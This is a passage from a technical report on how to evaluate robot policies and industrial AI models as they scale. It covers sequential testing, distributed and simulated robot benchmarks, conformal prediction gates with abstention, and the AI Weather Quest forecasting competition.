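Comparing two policies is harder because neither success rate is known. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a sequential method that aims to reach a decision in as few trials as possible, up to a set maximum. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to partial credit, where a policy earns points for completing part of a task. On simulated data, the easier comparisons ended well before their maximum of 1,000 trials, and scoring partial credit could require fewer trials than recording only success or failure.

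Partial credit measures something slightly different, though, because a policy can earn more of it by reaching and lifting more parcels while still dropping just as many on the way to the belt. Sequential tests also can't shorten the failure-free run needed to show that failures are rare. A warehouse still needs tens of thousands of picks to show a drop rate below one in 10,000, although it can reject a bad policy much sooner.

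### Sharing the work between laboratories

Another way to get more real trials is to divide them among many sites. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) did this with a network of seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. An evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random without revealing which they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why.

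Evaluators can choose any scene and task, so the tests cover far more situations than a fixed benchmark does. The setup has to match only between the two runs in a comparison, so evaluators don't have to reproduce the same table setting in seven cities.

To turn the preferences into a ranking, the researchers start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

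If θ_A is 0.4 higher than θ_B, evaluators should prefer A about 60% of the time. The standard model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, but here they do not. For example, a task that is trivial for both policies provides little evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore add hidden groups of tasks, each with its own difficulty, and allow a policy to be better at some groups than at others. The model estimates all of this from the preferences alone.

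The network made 612 comparisons among seven policies. The researchers also ran every policy on every task, 4,284 episodes in all, to obtain a reference ranking. The ranking from the network's comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional single-site test with the same number of episodes.

This is probably the best public evidence about how general robot policies compare in the real world, but it has too few comparisons to separate closely matched policies reliably. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so each pair was compared about 29 times. Detecting a 60% preference with 80% power takes about 190 direct comparisons. The model also uses indirect comparisons, through other policies that both members of a pair were compared with, but these are unlikely to make up the whole difference.

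The results are also limited for a buyer because they cover only one kind of arm, on tasks that university researchers chose. The ability scores are relative, since adding the same number to every policy's score θ leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The same scores could therefore describe seven policies that fail half the time or seven that hardly ever fail.

### Four simulated substitutes

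Simulated trials need no robot and no person to reset the scene. Researchers have recently compared several simulated tests with real ones, including RoboArena.

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 tabletop tasks in a physics simulator. The researchers fine-tuned their policies only on recordings from real robots, so none had been trained in the simulator. Each policy tried each task ten times. The best one, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of its attempts, so the benchmark is far from saturated. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, its success rate fell to 15.3%.

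*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system, which uses a video world model instead of a physics engine. Each simulated episode starts from the first camera images of a real RoboArena episode, and the policy acts in closed loop inside the generated video for 30 simulated seconds. A vision-language model then scores the video from 0 to 5. Evaluating eight policies on a total of 4,186 episodes took the equivalent of 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

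In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) reconstruct one workspace from a short video. The reconstruction supplies realistic images, while a physics engine moves simple shapes that represent the objects. Their main purpose is to generate training data, but they first checked the reconstruction by running the same policies in it and on the real arm.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a physics simulator. Engineers tuned its control settings until the simulated arm, following recorded commands, stayed within millimetres of the real one. The company tested one of its policies, trained only on real data, on eight tasks in simulation and on the real robot.

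| System | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab | Success rates of four policies with their RoboArena ratings | Rank correlation 1.00, linear correlation 0.68 |
| RoboWorld | Average scores of eight policies with their RoboArena scores | Rank correlation 0.970, linear correlation 0.989 |
| DREAM | Success rates of three policies, simulated and real, on each of two tasks | Same order on both tasks, linear correlations 0.98 and 0.99 |
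| X2Real | Results of one policy on eight tasks, simulated and real | Linear correlation 0.74 for success, 0.84 for progress |

These numbers measure different things. X2Real's correlation is calculated across tasks, so it shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks this policy is more likely to fail. It isn't evidence that the simulator can identify the better of two policies.

The samples are also small. A random ordering of four policies would match the real order one time in 24. With three policies, two unrelated sets of scores have a linear correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve. DREAM ran each policy 15 times per task, so one trial changes a success rate by 6.7 percentage points.

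RoboWorld has the strongest evidence, with eight policies and thousands of episodes. Its rank correlation of 0.970 is about what you would get if two neighbouring policies swapped places. But the linear correlation depends on the scoring. It fell from 0.989 to 0.944 when Jeon and colleagues replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Using success rates instead of the six-level scores lowered it to 0.901 with GPT-4o and 0.876 with Gemini.

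The six-level scores probably work better because they compensate for faults in the world model. If an object vanishes from the generated video while the robot is handling it, the policy can still earn up to four of the five points. That is fairer to the policy than recording a failure, but the average score is then not an estimate of how often the policy succeeds.

### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves open

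A high correlation is easy to get when the policies differ widely. Take eight policies whose real success rates are 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%, and a simulator whose estimates are off by five percentage points on average in either direction (more exactly, with a standard deviation of five). The expected correlation between simulated and real rates is about

r = σ_true/√(σ_true² + σ_error²) = 22.9/√(22.9² + 5²) ≈ 0.98,

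where σ_true is the spread of the real success rates and σ_error the spread of the simulator's errors.

If a warehouse used this simulator to choose between policies that really succeed in 94% and 96% of picks, the simulator would rank them correctly only about 61% of the time, little better than chance. Among five policies at 94%, 95%, 96%, 97% and 98%, the correlation would drop to about 0.27. The simulator's errors might be smaller near the top of the scale, but they would have to be much smaller for it to be useful here.

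The four policies tested in RoboLab's simulator succeeded in 28.0%, 15.5%, 5.0% and 3.4% of attempts. Anyone who watched the best and the worst for an hour could probably have ranked those two correctly. As with the driving benchmarks, telling strong systems from weak ones is the easy part of evaluation.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether a simulator gets the absolute failure rate right. If a simulator doubles every policy's failure rate, the ranking and the linear correlation are both perfect, but every failure rate is wrong. DREAM's simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. With only 15 trials per rate, that is a gap of one or two trials, but the simulated rate was lower in five of the six comparisons. An error of this size hardly matters when comparing two policies that really succeed 30% and 80% of the time. For a policy that really fails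 2% of the time, it would give a simulated failure rate of 9% to 16%.

Even similar success rates can hide different behaviour. In X2Real, the policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. But the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, whereas in a typical simulated success it needed about ten. This difference affects the success rate when a task allows no second try, as when the robot had to place a pair of glasses on a shelf. It succeeded in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones, because the legs of the glasses could fold after a failed placement, leaving the policy in a situation it had not seen in training.

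### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a simulator is biased, a tester can measure the bias on a small number of real trials and subtract it. Statisticians call a general version of this method prediction-powered inference, and Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots. The tester runs n real trials, recreates each one in the simulator, and runs N further trials in simulation only. The estimated real success rate is

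μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(X̃ᵢ)].

Here Yᵢ is the real result of trial i, and f(X̃ᵢ) is the simulated result in the matching scene. The left-hand sum runs over the N simulation-only trials. The right-hand sum, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, runs over the n matched pairs.

Say the parcel robot succeeds in 60% of 10,000 simulated picks. The tester also runs 100 real picks, of which 70 succeed, and recreates them in the simulator, where 64 succeed. The simulated success rate was six percentage points too low on these picks, so the corrected estimate is 60% + 6% = 66%.

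The gain in precision depends on how often the paired results differ. If nine of the 100 picks succeeded only in reality and three only in the simulator, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of about 6.8 percentage points. An estimate from the 100 real picks alone would have a margin of 9.0 points, and reducing that to 6.8 would take about 175 real picks.

The saving was smaller in the robot experiments, where Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials to test a single-task policy and a version of π0 trained on several tasks. They also give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The correction still protects against bias in that case, so a poor simulator widens the interval without making it misleading.

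That guarantee holds only if the tester chooses the real trials at random from the same set of conditions as the simulated ones. For example, a hundred picks chosen for convenience on a quiet morning can't correct a simulation of the whole working week. The result also applies only to those conditions and the policy tested, since another policy may run into different faults in the simulator.

A more basic problem for reliable systems is that the method helps only if simulated and real results differ at a rate below roughly the policy's failure rate. Suppose they still differ in 12 of 100 picks, but the policy now succeeds 95% of the time. The 100 real picks alone give a standard error of 2.2 points, while the corrected estimate has one of at least 3.2, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. Giving the simulated results less weight avoids this loss of precision, but then they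 improve the estimate very little.

Testing a policy that fails once in 1,000 picks would therefore require a simulator that predicts the outcome of individual picks correctly more than 99.9% of the time. None of the four systems above has been shown to be nearly this accurate. Their correlations compare averages over many trials, and a simulator can get the averages right while often being wrong about which picks will fail.

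### Will the agreement hold for stronger policies?

Weak policies often fail in ways that any decent simulator can reproduce. In one of RoboWorld's examples, a policy reaches for the wrong object in both the real episode and the generated one. A simulator can show this mistake without modeling friction accurately. As policies improve, such mistakes should become rarer, and a larger share of failures will probably involve slipping, bending and awkward contact, which are hard to simulate.

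X2Real found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success on its five easier tasks. Adding three tasks that require precise control lowered the correlation to 0.74, because the policy did much worse on them in the simulator than in reality. These results show that agreement weakens on harder tasks, but because they come from a single policy, they only suggest that it would weaken for better policies.

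The simulators leave out some conditions. Yang and colleagues say that RoboLab covers rigid objects on tabletops, doesn't fully capture cloth, cables or bags, and under-represents skills that require careful control of force. DREAM also assumes rigid objects and a static workspace, and X Square Robot chose tasks with mainly rigid objects for its comparison. The parcel robot handles soft packages, so these comparisons offer almost no evidence about its most common problem. A video world model could in principle learn how soft packages behave from recordings, but Jeon and colleagues list keeping objects consistent during long contact as a key unsolved difficulty.

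RoboWorld also edited its starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel and the inside of a spacecraft. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with their RoboArena scores, so the order of the policies held when the scenery in the generated video changed. Nobody ran the policies in a real mine, where dust and uneven ground might have changed the order.

Another risk is that developers can widen the exploitability gap by training or selecting policies in the same simulator that later tests them. X Square Robot warns that developers can tune a policy to a repeatable simulated test, in the extreme by memorising particular scenes or fixing the random seeds. It keeps the training scenes separate from the test scenes and can generate new scenes. This makes memorisation harder but doesn't remove errors that all the scenes share, such as a simulated gripper that holds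 too well.

The published comparisons mostly avoid this risk, but that also limits what they show. RoboLab and X2Real used policies trained on real data when they measured how well simulated results agreed with results on real robots. Sato and colleagues did the same for DREAM, then trained other policies on simulated data and tested them on the real arm. Testing on the real arm was the right choice, but it doesn't show whether the reconstruction would have ranked those policies correctly.

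Simulators might still keep pace with policies. RoboWorld's video model started from one with only 1.3 billion parameters, and a larger one trained on more robot recordings might handle contact better. A stronger policy may also be less sensitive to odd lighting or blurred textures in a simulator, which would reduce one source of disagreement between simulated and real results.

Testers can find out whether a simulator is accurate for strong policies only by running those policies on real robots, which again takes many trials. To check a simulated failure rate of one in 10,000 picks, they need enough real picks to see several failures. Simulated trials can't replace these, because the test is of the simulator's own accuracy.

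Simulation is still useful when testers don't need an accurate failure rate. They can use it to eliminate bad policies before trying them on a robot. They can also search thousands of simulated arrangements for one that makes the policy fail. If the real arm then fails in the same arrangement, they have found a real fault, even if the simulator is unreliable on average. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence about the policy.

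Once a line is running, the warehouse may hardly need a simulator to measure how often parcels are dropped. If the true drop rate is 0.5%, a test of about 2,000 picks has an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. At the 1,500 parcels an hour that Robotera claims, the test would take about 80 minutes.

Showing that the arm strikes a person at most once in a million picks would require three million picks without a strike, or 2,000 hours for one robot at 1,500 picks an hour. The 45 robots in Hangzhou could make that many picks in about two days, but the picks would count only if people came as close to the arms as they will in normal use. The warehouse can't ethically use its staff for this, so it would have to use dummies, physical barriers and simulation. It would then have very few real events to check the simulator against.

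## Can guarantees about uncertainty survive a change of model?

A system that can abstain, or decline to act when the uncertainty is too great, doesn't have to be reliable in every situation. Abstention helps only if the system can detect when its predictions may be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for this, uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction, with a guarantee of how often the true outcome will fall inside. The method needs only predictions from the model, so it works for a model of any size.

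### From past errors to a margin

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it in roughly these steps.

1. Set aside n cases that the model did not train on, known as calibration data.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model is badly wrong, such as the size of its error.
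3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and find the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, form the set of all outcomes that would score no higher than this.

Suppose a model predicts the peak temperature in a chemical reactor over the next hour. The plant's operators have 99 calibration cases and want 95% coverage, meaning a 95% chance that the interval contains the true peak temperature. Then k is (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 4 degrees, a prediction of 184 degrees becomes an interval from 180 to 188 degrees.

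The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 4 degrees.

This argument doesn't depend on how accurate the model is. A model that guessed at random would also reach 95% coverage, but its intervals would be too wide to be useful. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the choice of score largely determines how useful the sets are. For example, dividing each error by the disagreement among several copies of the model can make the intervals narrow in easy cases and wide in hard ones. The contract for the parcel robot already lists a measure of this kind.

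### What a larger model changes

When the developer delivers a larger reactor model, the plant can run it on the 99 stored cases and find the new 95th smallest error. If that error is 2.5 degrees and the safety limit is 190 degrees, the plant can act on predictions of up to 187.5 degrees instead of 186, so it abstains less often. The abstention rate can keep falling after success rates have become too similar to tell models apart, until the remaining errors come only from unpredictable variation in the plant.

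The stored cases must be new to the larger model. If its training data included old logs from the plant, its errors on those cases will be smaller than on new ones, and the margin will be too narrow. Trying many models and keeping the one with the narrowest margin on the same cases also makes the margin too narrow, though usually by less.

There is little direct evidence about how quickly the margin shrinks with scale. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) measures coverage and interval width for several training set sizes, which is the right kind of check. None of the robot and plant studies below measures how they change with the number of parameters.

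Rescoring stored cases is enough to calibrate a new model when the outcomes don't depend on the model. A robot policy's actions affect the outcomes, so calibrating a new policy takes new trials.

### One plant decision

*Post-AGI Physical World Foundation Models*, the ICLR proposal that calls for "evaluation contracts", applies conformal prediction to industrial plants. A pre-trained model would read a plant's sensor data and event logs. Its core would stay fixed, and small added components based on a diagram of the process would adapt it to each plant. Calibration would take place in shadow mode, separately for each operating regime, such as start-up or full load. A gate would then recommend an intervention only if every trajectory in the calibrated set stayed within the safety limits, and otherwise abstain.

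With invented numbers, one decision could go like this:

1. The reactor is at normal load, and the operators want to raise the feed rate by 5%. The model predicts the temperature for each minute of the next hour, with a peak of 184 degrees.
2. The software looks up the margin for normal load. Each of the 99 calibration cases is the full hour after an earlier change, scored by the largest gap between predicted and actual temperature. The 95th smallest gap is 4 degrees.
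3. The set contains every temperature curve that stays within 4 degrees of the prediction. The hottest peaks at 188 degrees, below the limit of 190, so the gate recommends the change.
4. The operators then ask about an 8% increase. The predicted peak is 187 degrees and the hottest curve reaches 191, so the gate abstains and the feed rate stays as it is.

The gate would block even the 5% increase at full load if the margin there were 7 degrees and the prediction stayed the same. With the larger model's margin of 2.5 degrees, it would allow the 8% increase at normal load.

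The scores cover whole hours because the minutes within an hour are not exchangeable. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates a world model on whole trajectories for the same reason.

If the true curve is in the set and every curve in the set is safe, the outcome is safe. So on average, at most 5% of all decisions recommend a change that breaks the limit. These decisions include refusals, so the failure rate among recommended changes may be higher.

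*Post-AGI Physical World Foundation Models* is still a blueprint, and no test of it seems to have been published. One difficulty is that the calibration cases in shadow mode come from changes the operators chose themselves, and the operators will make different changes once they follow the model's recommendations.

### The nearest test

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested a related gate in simulation, one that gives one decision per control policy rather than one per intervention. Its "deployment contract" specifies the stresses the policy must handle, a maximum failure probability of 5%, a 10% error rate for the conformal step, and a conventional controller as a fallback.

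The software searches for conditions close to the boundary between safe and unsafe operation. A small neural network uses the results to estimate the policy's risk of failure, p̂. The conformal step adds a margin q, calculated from about 500 calibration policies. The gate deploys the policy if p̂ + q is at most 5%, rejects it if p̂ alone exceeds 5%, and otherwise abstains.

On a simulated paper machine and a public benchmark of a chemical plant, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing gate. This result depended on the contract describing the conditions correctly. When the conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the unsafe share rose to 19.4%, though regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%. Moving the gate from one process to another raised the unsafe share to 12–15%, which is a reason for caution about any scheme that relies on transfer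 between plants.

The calibration cases here are policies, produced by 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds each. The guarantee covers another policy produced in the same way. A policy with ten times the parameters would not be exchangeable with these, so the developer would have to train a new pool of large policies to restore the guarantee. This takes far more compute than rescoring a temperature model on stored cases.

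### Coverage is an average

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all cases, so the misses can cluster in one regime. If start-ups make up 5% of decisions, the intervals could be wrong at every start-up and still have 95% coverage overall. Calibrating each regime separately prevents this. *ConfGuard* (2026) does so for a model that predicts how much longer a machine will last. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form on which developers report coverage and average interval width for every test scenario.

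Someone still has to define the regimes. If cold start-ups are harder to predict than warm ones, a single margin for all start-ups can have good coverage overall but poor coverage of the cold ones.

The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets that the plant might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for the true coverage with one particular set. With 99 cases and a 95% target, that coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5, so it usually lies between about 90% and 98%. They suggest roughly 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

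A low target error rate requires many cases to produce any margin at all. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states that the k-th smallest score exists only if k is no larger than n. So n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 cases for an error rate of 5% and 999 for 0.1%. With 998 cases, the set for a 0.1% error rate includes every possible temperature, so the gate always abstains.

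With 999 cases, the margin equals the largest error among them, and there is about a 14% chance that the true error rate is more than twice the target. A plant with 12 regimes would need about 12,000 cases, and a rare regime such as an emergency shutdown may never produce the 999 cases it needs. A larger model narrows the margin but doesn't reduce the number of cases needed, just as it doesn't make rare failures easier to count.

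### When the new model chooses the actions

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a machine that wears out. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes exchangeability as a statistical version of a stable, in-control process. A reactor's catalyst ages and its sensors get dirty, so last year's errors may be smaller than this year's.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, is one remedy for drift. It widens the intervals after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target even under drift, but the misses may still cluster. The method also needs to observe outcomes, and when the gate refuses a change, no one sees what would have happened.

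Drift can also come from the new model itself. A planner that uses a different world model will choose different actions, and the model may predict those actions less well. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, isolated this effect by keeping a world model fixed and changing only the mix of actions. They used 192 recorded steps from a real robot arm that picked, pushed and folded objects. The model's errors tended to be larger for larger movements. When the calibration data contained mostly small movements and the model was then used on mostly large ones, prediction sets meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time did so only 55% of the time.

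They corrected this by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new actions. Suppose 90 of 100 past changes at the reactor were small and 10 were large, and under the new model half of the changes will be large. Each small change then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each large one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Instead of taking the 95th smallest error, the software adds up the weights from the smallest error upward and takes the error at which the sum reaches 95% of the total.

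Weighting reduces the usable evidence. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. In the reactor example, the 100 changes have an effective sample size of 36, so they provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

Mittal and Gupta estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old actions from new ones, a method that needs no outcomes from the new policy. Coverage returned to 90.9%, but the effective sample size fell from 500 to 73. Capping the weights at five raised the effective sample size to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

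The experiment was close to ideal for this method because the shift depended on a single known quantity, which the classifier received as its input, and the physics stayed the same. The guarantee also covers only one step ahead. If a new policy makes movements that never occur in the calibration data, weighting can't correct for them.

Larger models may make the problem worse. In the physics benchmark by Chu and colleagues, larger models improved more in familiar conditions than with unfamiliar time steps. An error margin calibrated in familiar conditions would therefore shrink faster than the errors in unfamiliar ones, and more of the outcomes there would fall outside it. The larger model's stated uncertainty would then be less reliable in the conditions where an operator most needs it.

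### How a gate can look safe

A low rate of unsafe recommendations is weak evidence that a gate works, because a gate that always abstains never recommends anything unsafe. If operators propose 1,000 changes to the reactor and 40 would break a safety limit, a gate that always abstains would avoid recommending those 40, but only by abstaining on all 1,000.

| Gate | Changes recommended | Unsafe ones among them | Unsafe share of all 1,000 | Unsafe share of recommendations | Safe changes refused |
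|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Gate A | 800 | 8 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 168 |
| Gate B | 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 10.0% | 915 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 960 |

Of all 1,000 changes, gate B recommends fewer unsafe ones than gate A. But a change that gate B recommends is ten times as likely to break the limit as one that gate A recommends, and more than twice as likely as a change made with no gate. The conformal guarantee limits only the unsafe share of all decisions, and every row of the table meets a 5% target.

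*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot example, a gate for vision-language-action models in the simulated tasks of LIBERO. The policy generates several candidate movements, and the software picks the best one. A small network then estimates the risk that this movement would press too hard on something, and the gate rejects the movement if the estimate is too high.

Without the gate, 8.6% of movements used excessive force. With a target of 5%, the gate allowed 78% of movements, and the median share of those that used excessive force was 2.7%. With a target of 1%, it allowed none, so the robot never used excessive force but also completed no tasks. The calibration set held only 75 decisions, too few to support any target below 1/76, or about 1.3%.

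Even at 5%, the gate may have reduced the number of tasks the robot completed. Reported task success rose from 68% without the gate to 70% with it, but refusing an attempt can't by itself turn a failure into a success, so the 70% probably leaves out the refused attempts. If so, the robot completed about 0.78 × 70%, or 55%, of all the tasks it was given.

Singh and colleagues present their bound as a limit on the violation rate among executed movements, but their calibration formula counts violations as a share of all decisions, as in the fourth column of the table. This may be one reason the rate among executed movements stayed within 5% on only 86% of their random splits of the data. In a larger run, calibrating each task separately raised the share of splits within the limit from 71% to 93% for the worst task, while the share of movements allowed fell from 80% to 74%.

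Disagreement among the candidate movements was almost unrelated to violations. It mostly measured the random noise that the software had added to create the candidates, with a correlation of 0.98. The parcel robot's contract uses a different score, disagreement among separately trained copies, but the warehouse should still check whether that score is higher for picks that end in a drop.

In reports on gates, "coverage" can mean how often the gate decides rather than how often a set contains the truth. Jang and colleagues use it for the share of policies that the gate either deploys or rejects, which was 88.6%. A gate that rejected every policy would score 100% on this measure. A contract should therefore state, for each regime, how often the gate permits action, how often the permitted actions fail, and how many safe actions it refuses.

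It should also cover what happens when the gate abstains, because the fallback can fail too. In tests by Jang and colleagues, the robust version of a conventional controller was unsafe in 11.2% of cases, more than twice the rate for the policies that passed their gate. Their actual fallback has tighter limits and may do better. Stopping is also risky for a robot holding a parcel over the belt or a car in a live traffic lane.

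### Calibrating again

A gate tuned to one model can fail on another. When Singh and colleagues applied a risk network trained on OpenVLA-OFT to another policy, π0-FAST, the violation rate stayed within the target on only 42% of the splits. With a network trained and calibrated for π0-FAST, it stayed within the target on 84%.

The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), written about models for the US Department of Energy, recommends mandatory requalification after any change to the data, model, controller or operating conditions. A model that no longer meets its criteria could return to shadow mode until it meets them again.

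How long this takes depends on how quickly the system produces new cases. A warehouse robot handling 1,500 parcels an hour, the rate Robotera claims, makes 999 picks in 40 minutes, though picks from one session would not represent a whole season. A reactor whose operators change the feed rate three times a day takes 11 months to produce 999 cases, and the developer may well deliver another model before then.

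## What would a benchmark need in order to survive scaling?

A benchmark survives scaling if its results still support the same decision when it is used to test a larger model. Nobody seems to have shown this for a physical system over several generations of models. But the failures described in earlier sections suggest eight requirements, some with much better evidence than others.

| Requirement | What it prevents | Main cost | Support so far |
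|---|---|---|---|
| A declared decision and operating domain | Buyers applying a score to a use nobody tested | Many scores instead of one | Replays of existing datasets, no field trial |
| A measure with no near ceiling | Strong models bunching at the top | More trials as failures get rarer | Arithmetic |
| Cases that did not exist at training time | Memorised answers | Waiting, or experts' time | Strong for leaked answers, weaker for other shortcuts |
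| Hidden sites and hardware | Tuning a model to one known setup | Duplicate equipment and staff | Indirect, mostly from simulation |
| Safety limits that success can't offset | Trading injuries for throughput | Refusing some models that are better on average | A value judgement |
| Scored abstention | Looking safe by doing nothing | Agreeing on a price for refusals | Arithmetic and small studies of gates |
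| A new check of each proxy for each model generation | Trusting a curve fitted to older models | Real trials for every release | Many measured failures of proxies |
| Rules for revising or retiring the test | Choosing models by scores that no longer separate them | Breaks in the record | Good evidence of the need, none for particular rules |

Part of declaring an operating domain is stating how common each condition will be, because a change in the mix can push an unchanged fleet below its target success rate. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical fleet whose hardest kind of work grows from 5% to 20% of the total. Its overall success rate falls from 96.2% to about 94.3%, below the required 95%. If testers publish a result for each condition, buyers can estimate the overall success rate for their own mix.

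The ceiling depends partly on the units. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks small, but it means ten times as many picks between failures. Counting this way makes the difference easier to see but no easier to measure, because both figures come from the same trials. Decision cost also keeps large differences visible if the remaining failures are expensive. Measuring how long a robot works without help captures problems that build up during a shift, such as a fallen parcel that blocks later picks. However, one shift gives only a few such results, while the same hours would give thousands of separate picks.

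Testers can write fresh cases. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, used language models to write exam questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. They can generate a new set if the old one leaks. Experts still spent 118 hours checking samples, or about 24 minutes per question. In the random samples, they found errors in 3% of the machine-learning questions and none in finance.

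*Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) tests physical modelling with 232 tasks in Modelica, a language that describes physical systems as equations. To limit contamination, the benchmark avoids using public examples unchanged. A program outside the agent's control scores each submission. The same language model solved 202 tasks with one set of surrounding software and 185 with another, so a contract has to specify that software as well as the model.

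A model that has memorised a textbook can do well even on newly written questions based on it. It is safer to have models predict events that haven't happened yet, as one weather competition does.

### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF, the European weather centre, has run the AI Weather Quest since 2025. Teams forecast a week's temperature, air pressure and rainfall around the world, three and four weeks in advance. At this range, many forecasts do worse than climatology, which predicts only what is usual for the time of year. The World Meteorological Organization held an earlier challenge in 2021, which brought modest progress, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

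The timetable in ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts* prevents models of any size from training on the outcomes they are tested on, because teams must submit their forecasts before the scored period begins. In the round that starts on Thursday 12 November 2026, teams may use data only up to the first minute of that day and must submit by the end of Sunday 15 November. The first scored week begins on 30 November, and ECMWF publishes the scores on 18 December.

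Several other rules limit what teams can do:

- Each team may enter up to three models and should change them as little as possible during a 13-week period.
- Teams may build on other centres' forecasts but not copy them, according to ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026). There is no prize money.
- To appear in the ranking for a period, a model must submit every week. This rule, from ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, stops teams from sitting out the weeks that look hard.
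- ECMWF publishes the forecasts once submissions close, along with the code that scores them.

For each place, a team gives the probability of five ranges that have been equally common in the past, such as the coldest fifth of weeks. The ranked probability skill score is

RPSS = 1 − Σₖ (Yₖ − Oₖ)² / Σₖ (Pₖ − Oₖ)².

Here Yₖ is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in range k or a lower one, Pₖ is the same probability under climatology, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome falls in one of those ranges and 0 otherwise. To score a whole period, ECMWF sums the numerator and denominator separately over all weeks and places before dividing. Climatology scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

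No real forecast at this range could come near 1. Suppose the true chances of the five ranges are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and a forecaster knows them exactly. That forecaster would score only about 0.08 over many such weeks, and nobody could do better. The highest attainable score depends on how predictable the weather is, which nobody knows precisely. The Quest therefore has no obvious ceiling, but it is also hard to say how much room for improvement remains.

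*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams submitted forecasts under 74 model names in the first six months of the competition. Students led about a quarter of the teams, and large technology companies about a tenth. ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026) reports that only seven of the 18 teams eligible for the overall ranking from December to February beat climatology.

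A model called MicroDuet came first in both opening periods. Its developers, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), report in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* that it was also the only entry to beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast significantly on all three quantities. For rainfall from September to November, it scored 0.06–0.07, while the physics-based forecasts of six weather centres all scored below zero. In a test on past years, the developers' method had scored roughly 0.07 for rainfall when applied to ECMWF's forecasts, so in this case the retrospective score was close to the live one.

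MicroDuet learns the systematic errors of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and corrects them, which takes little computing power. Among models trained only on past weather, the best one significantly beat the physics-based forecast only for rainfall. The Quest can evidently separate different approaches, but it can't isolate the effect of scale because the entries differ in design, data and size all at once.

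The top rankings may not be stable. For March to May 2026, ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists three top scorers who presented their work, and MicroDuet's team isn't among them. Other teams may have improved, or the season may have suited their methods.

More models beat climatology as the year went on, which Talib and colleagues first took as a sign that teams were refining their systems. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) later attributed much of the increase to new entrants, while the number of established models that beat climatology stayed fairly stable. Scores were also especially high during recent heatwaves, so a rise from one period to the next may partly reflect more predictable weather. Comparing each model with the physics-based forecasts for the same weeks reduces this effect.

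The Quest isn't fully independent. ECMWF enters its own AI models, including the one described in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), and scores all entrants against its own reconstruction of the weather. A lead author of the MicroDuet paper sits on the Quest's advisory board. These ties matter less than they would in a closed test, because outsiders can download the forecasts and recompute the scores. ECMWF can also change or end the competition at any time without giving a reason, which is a weakness in a test meant to run for many years.

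### Sites, safety limits and proxies

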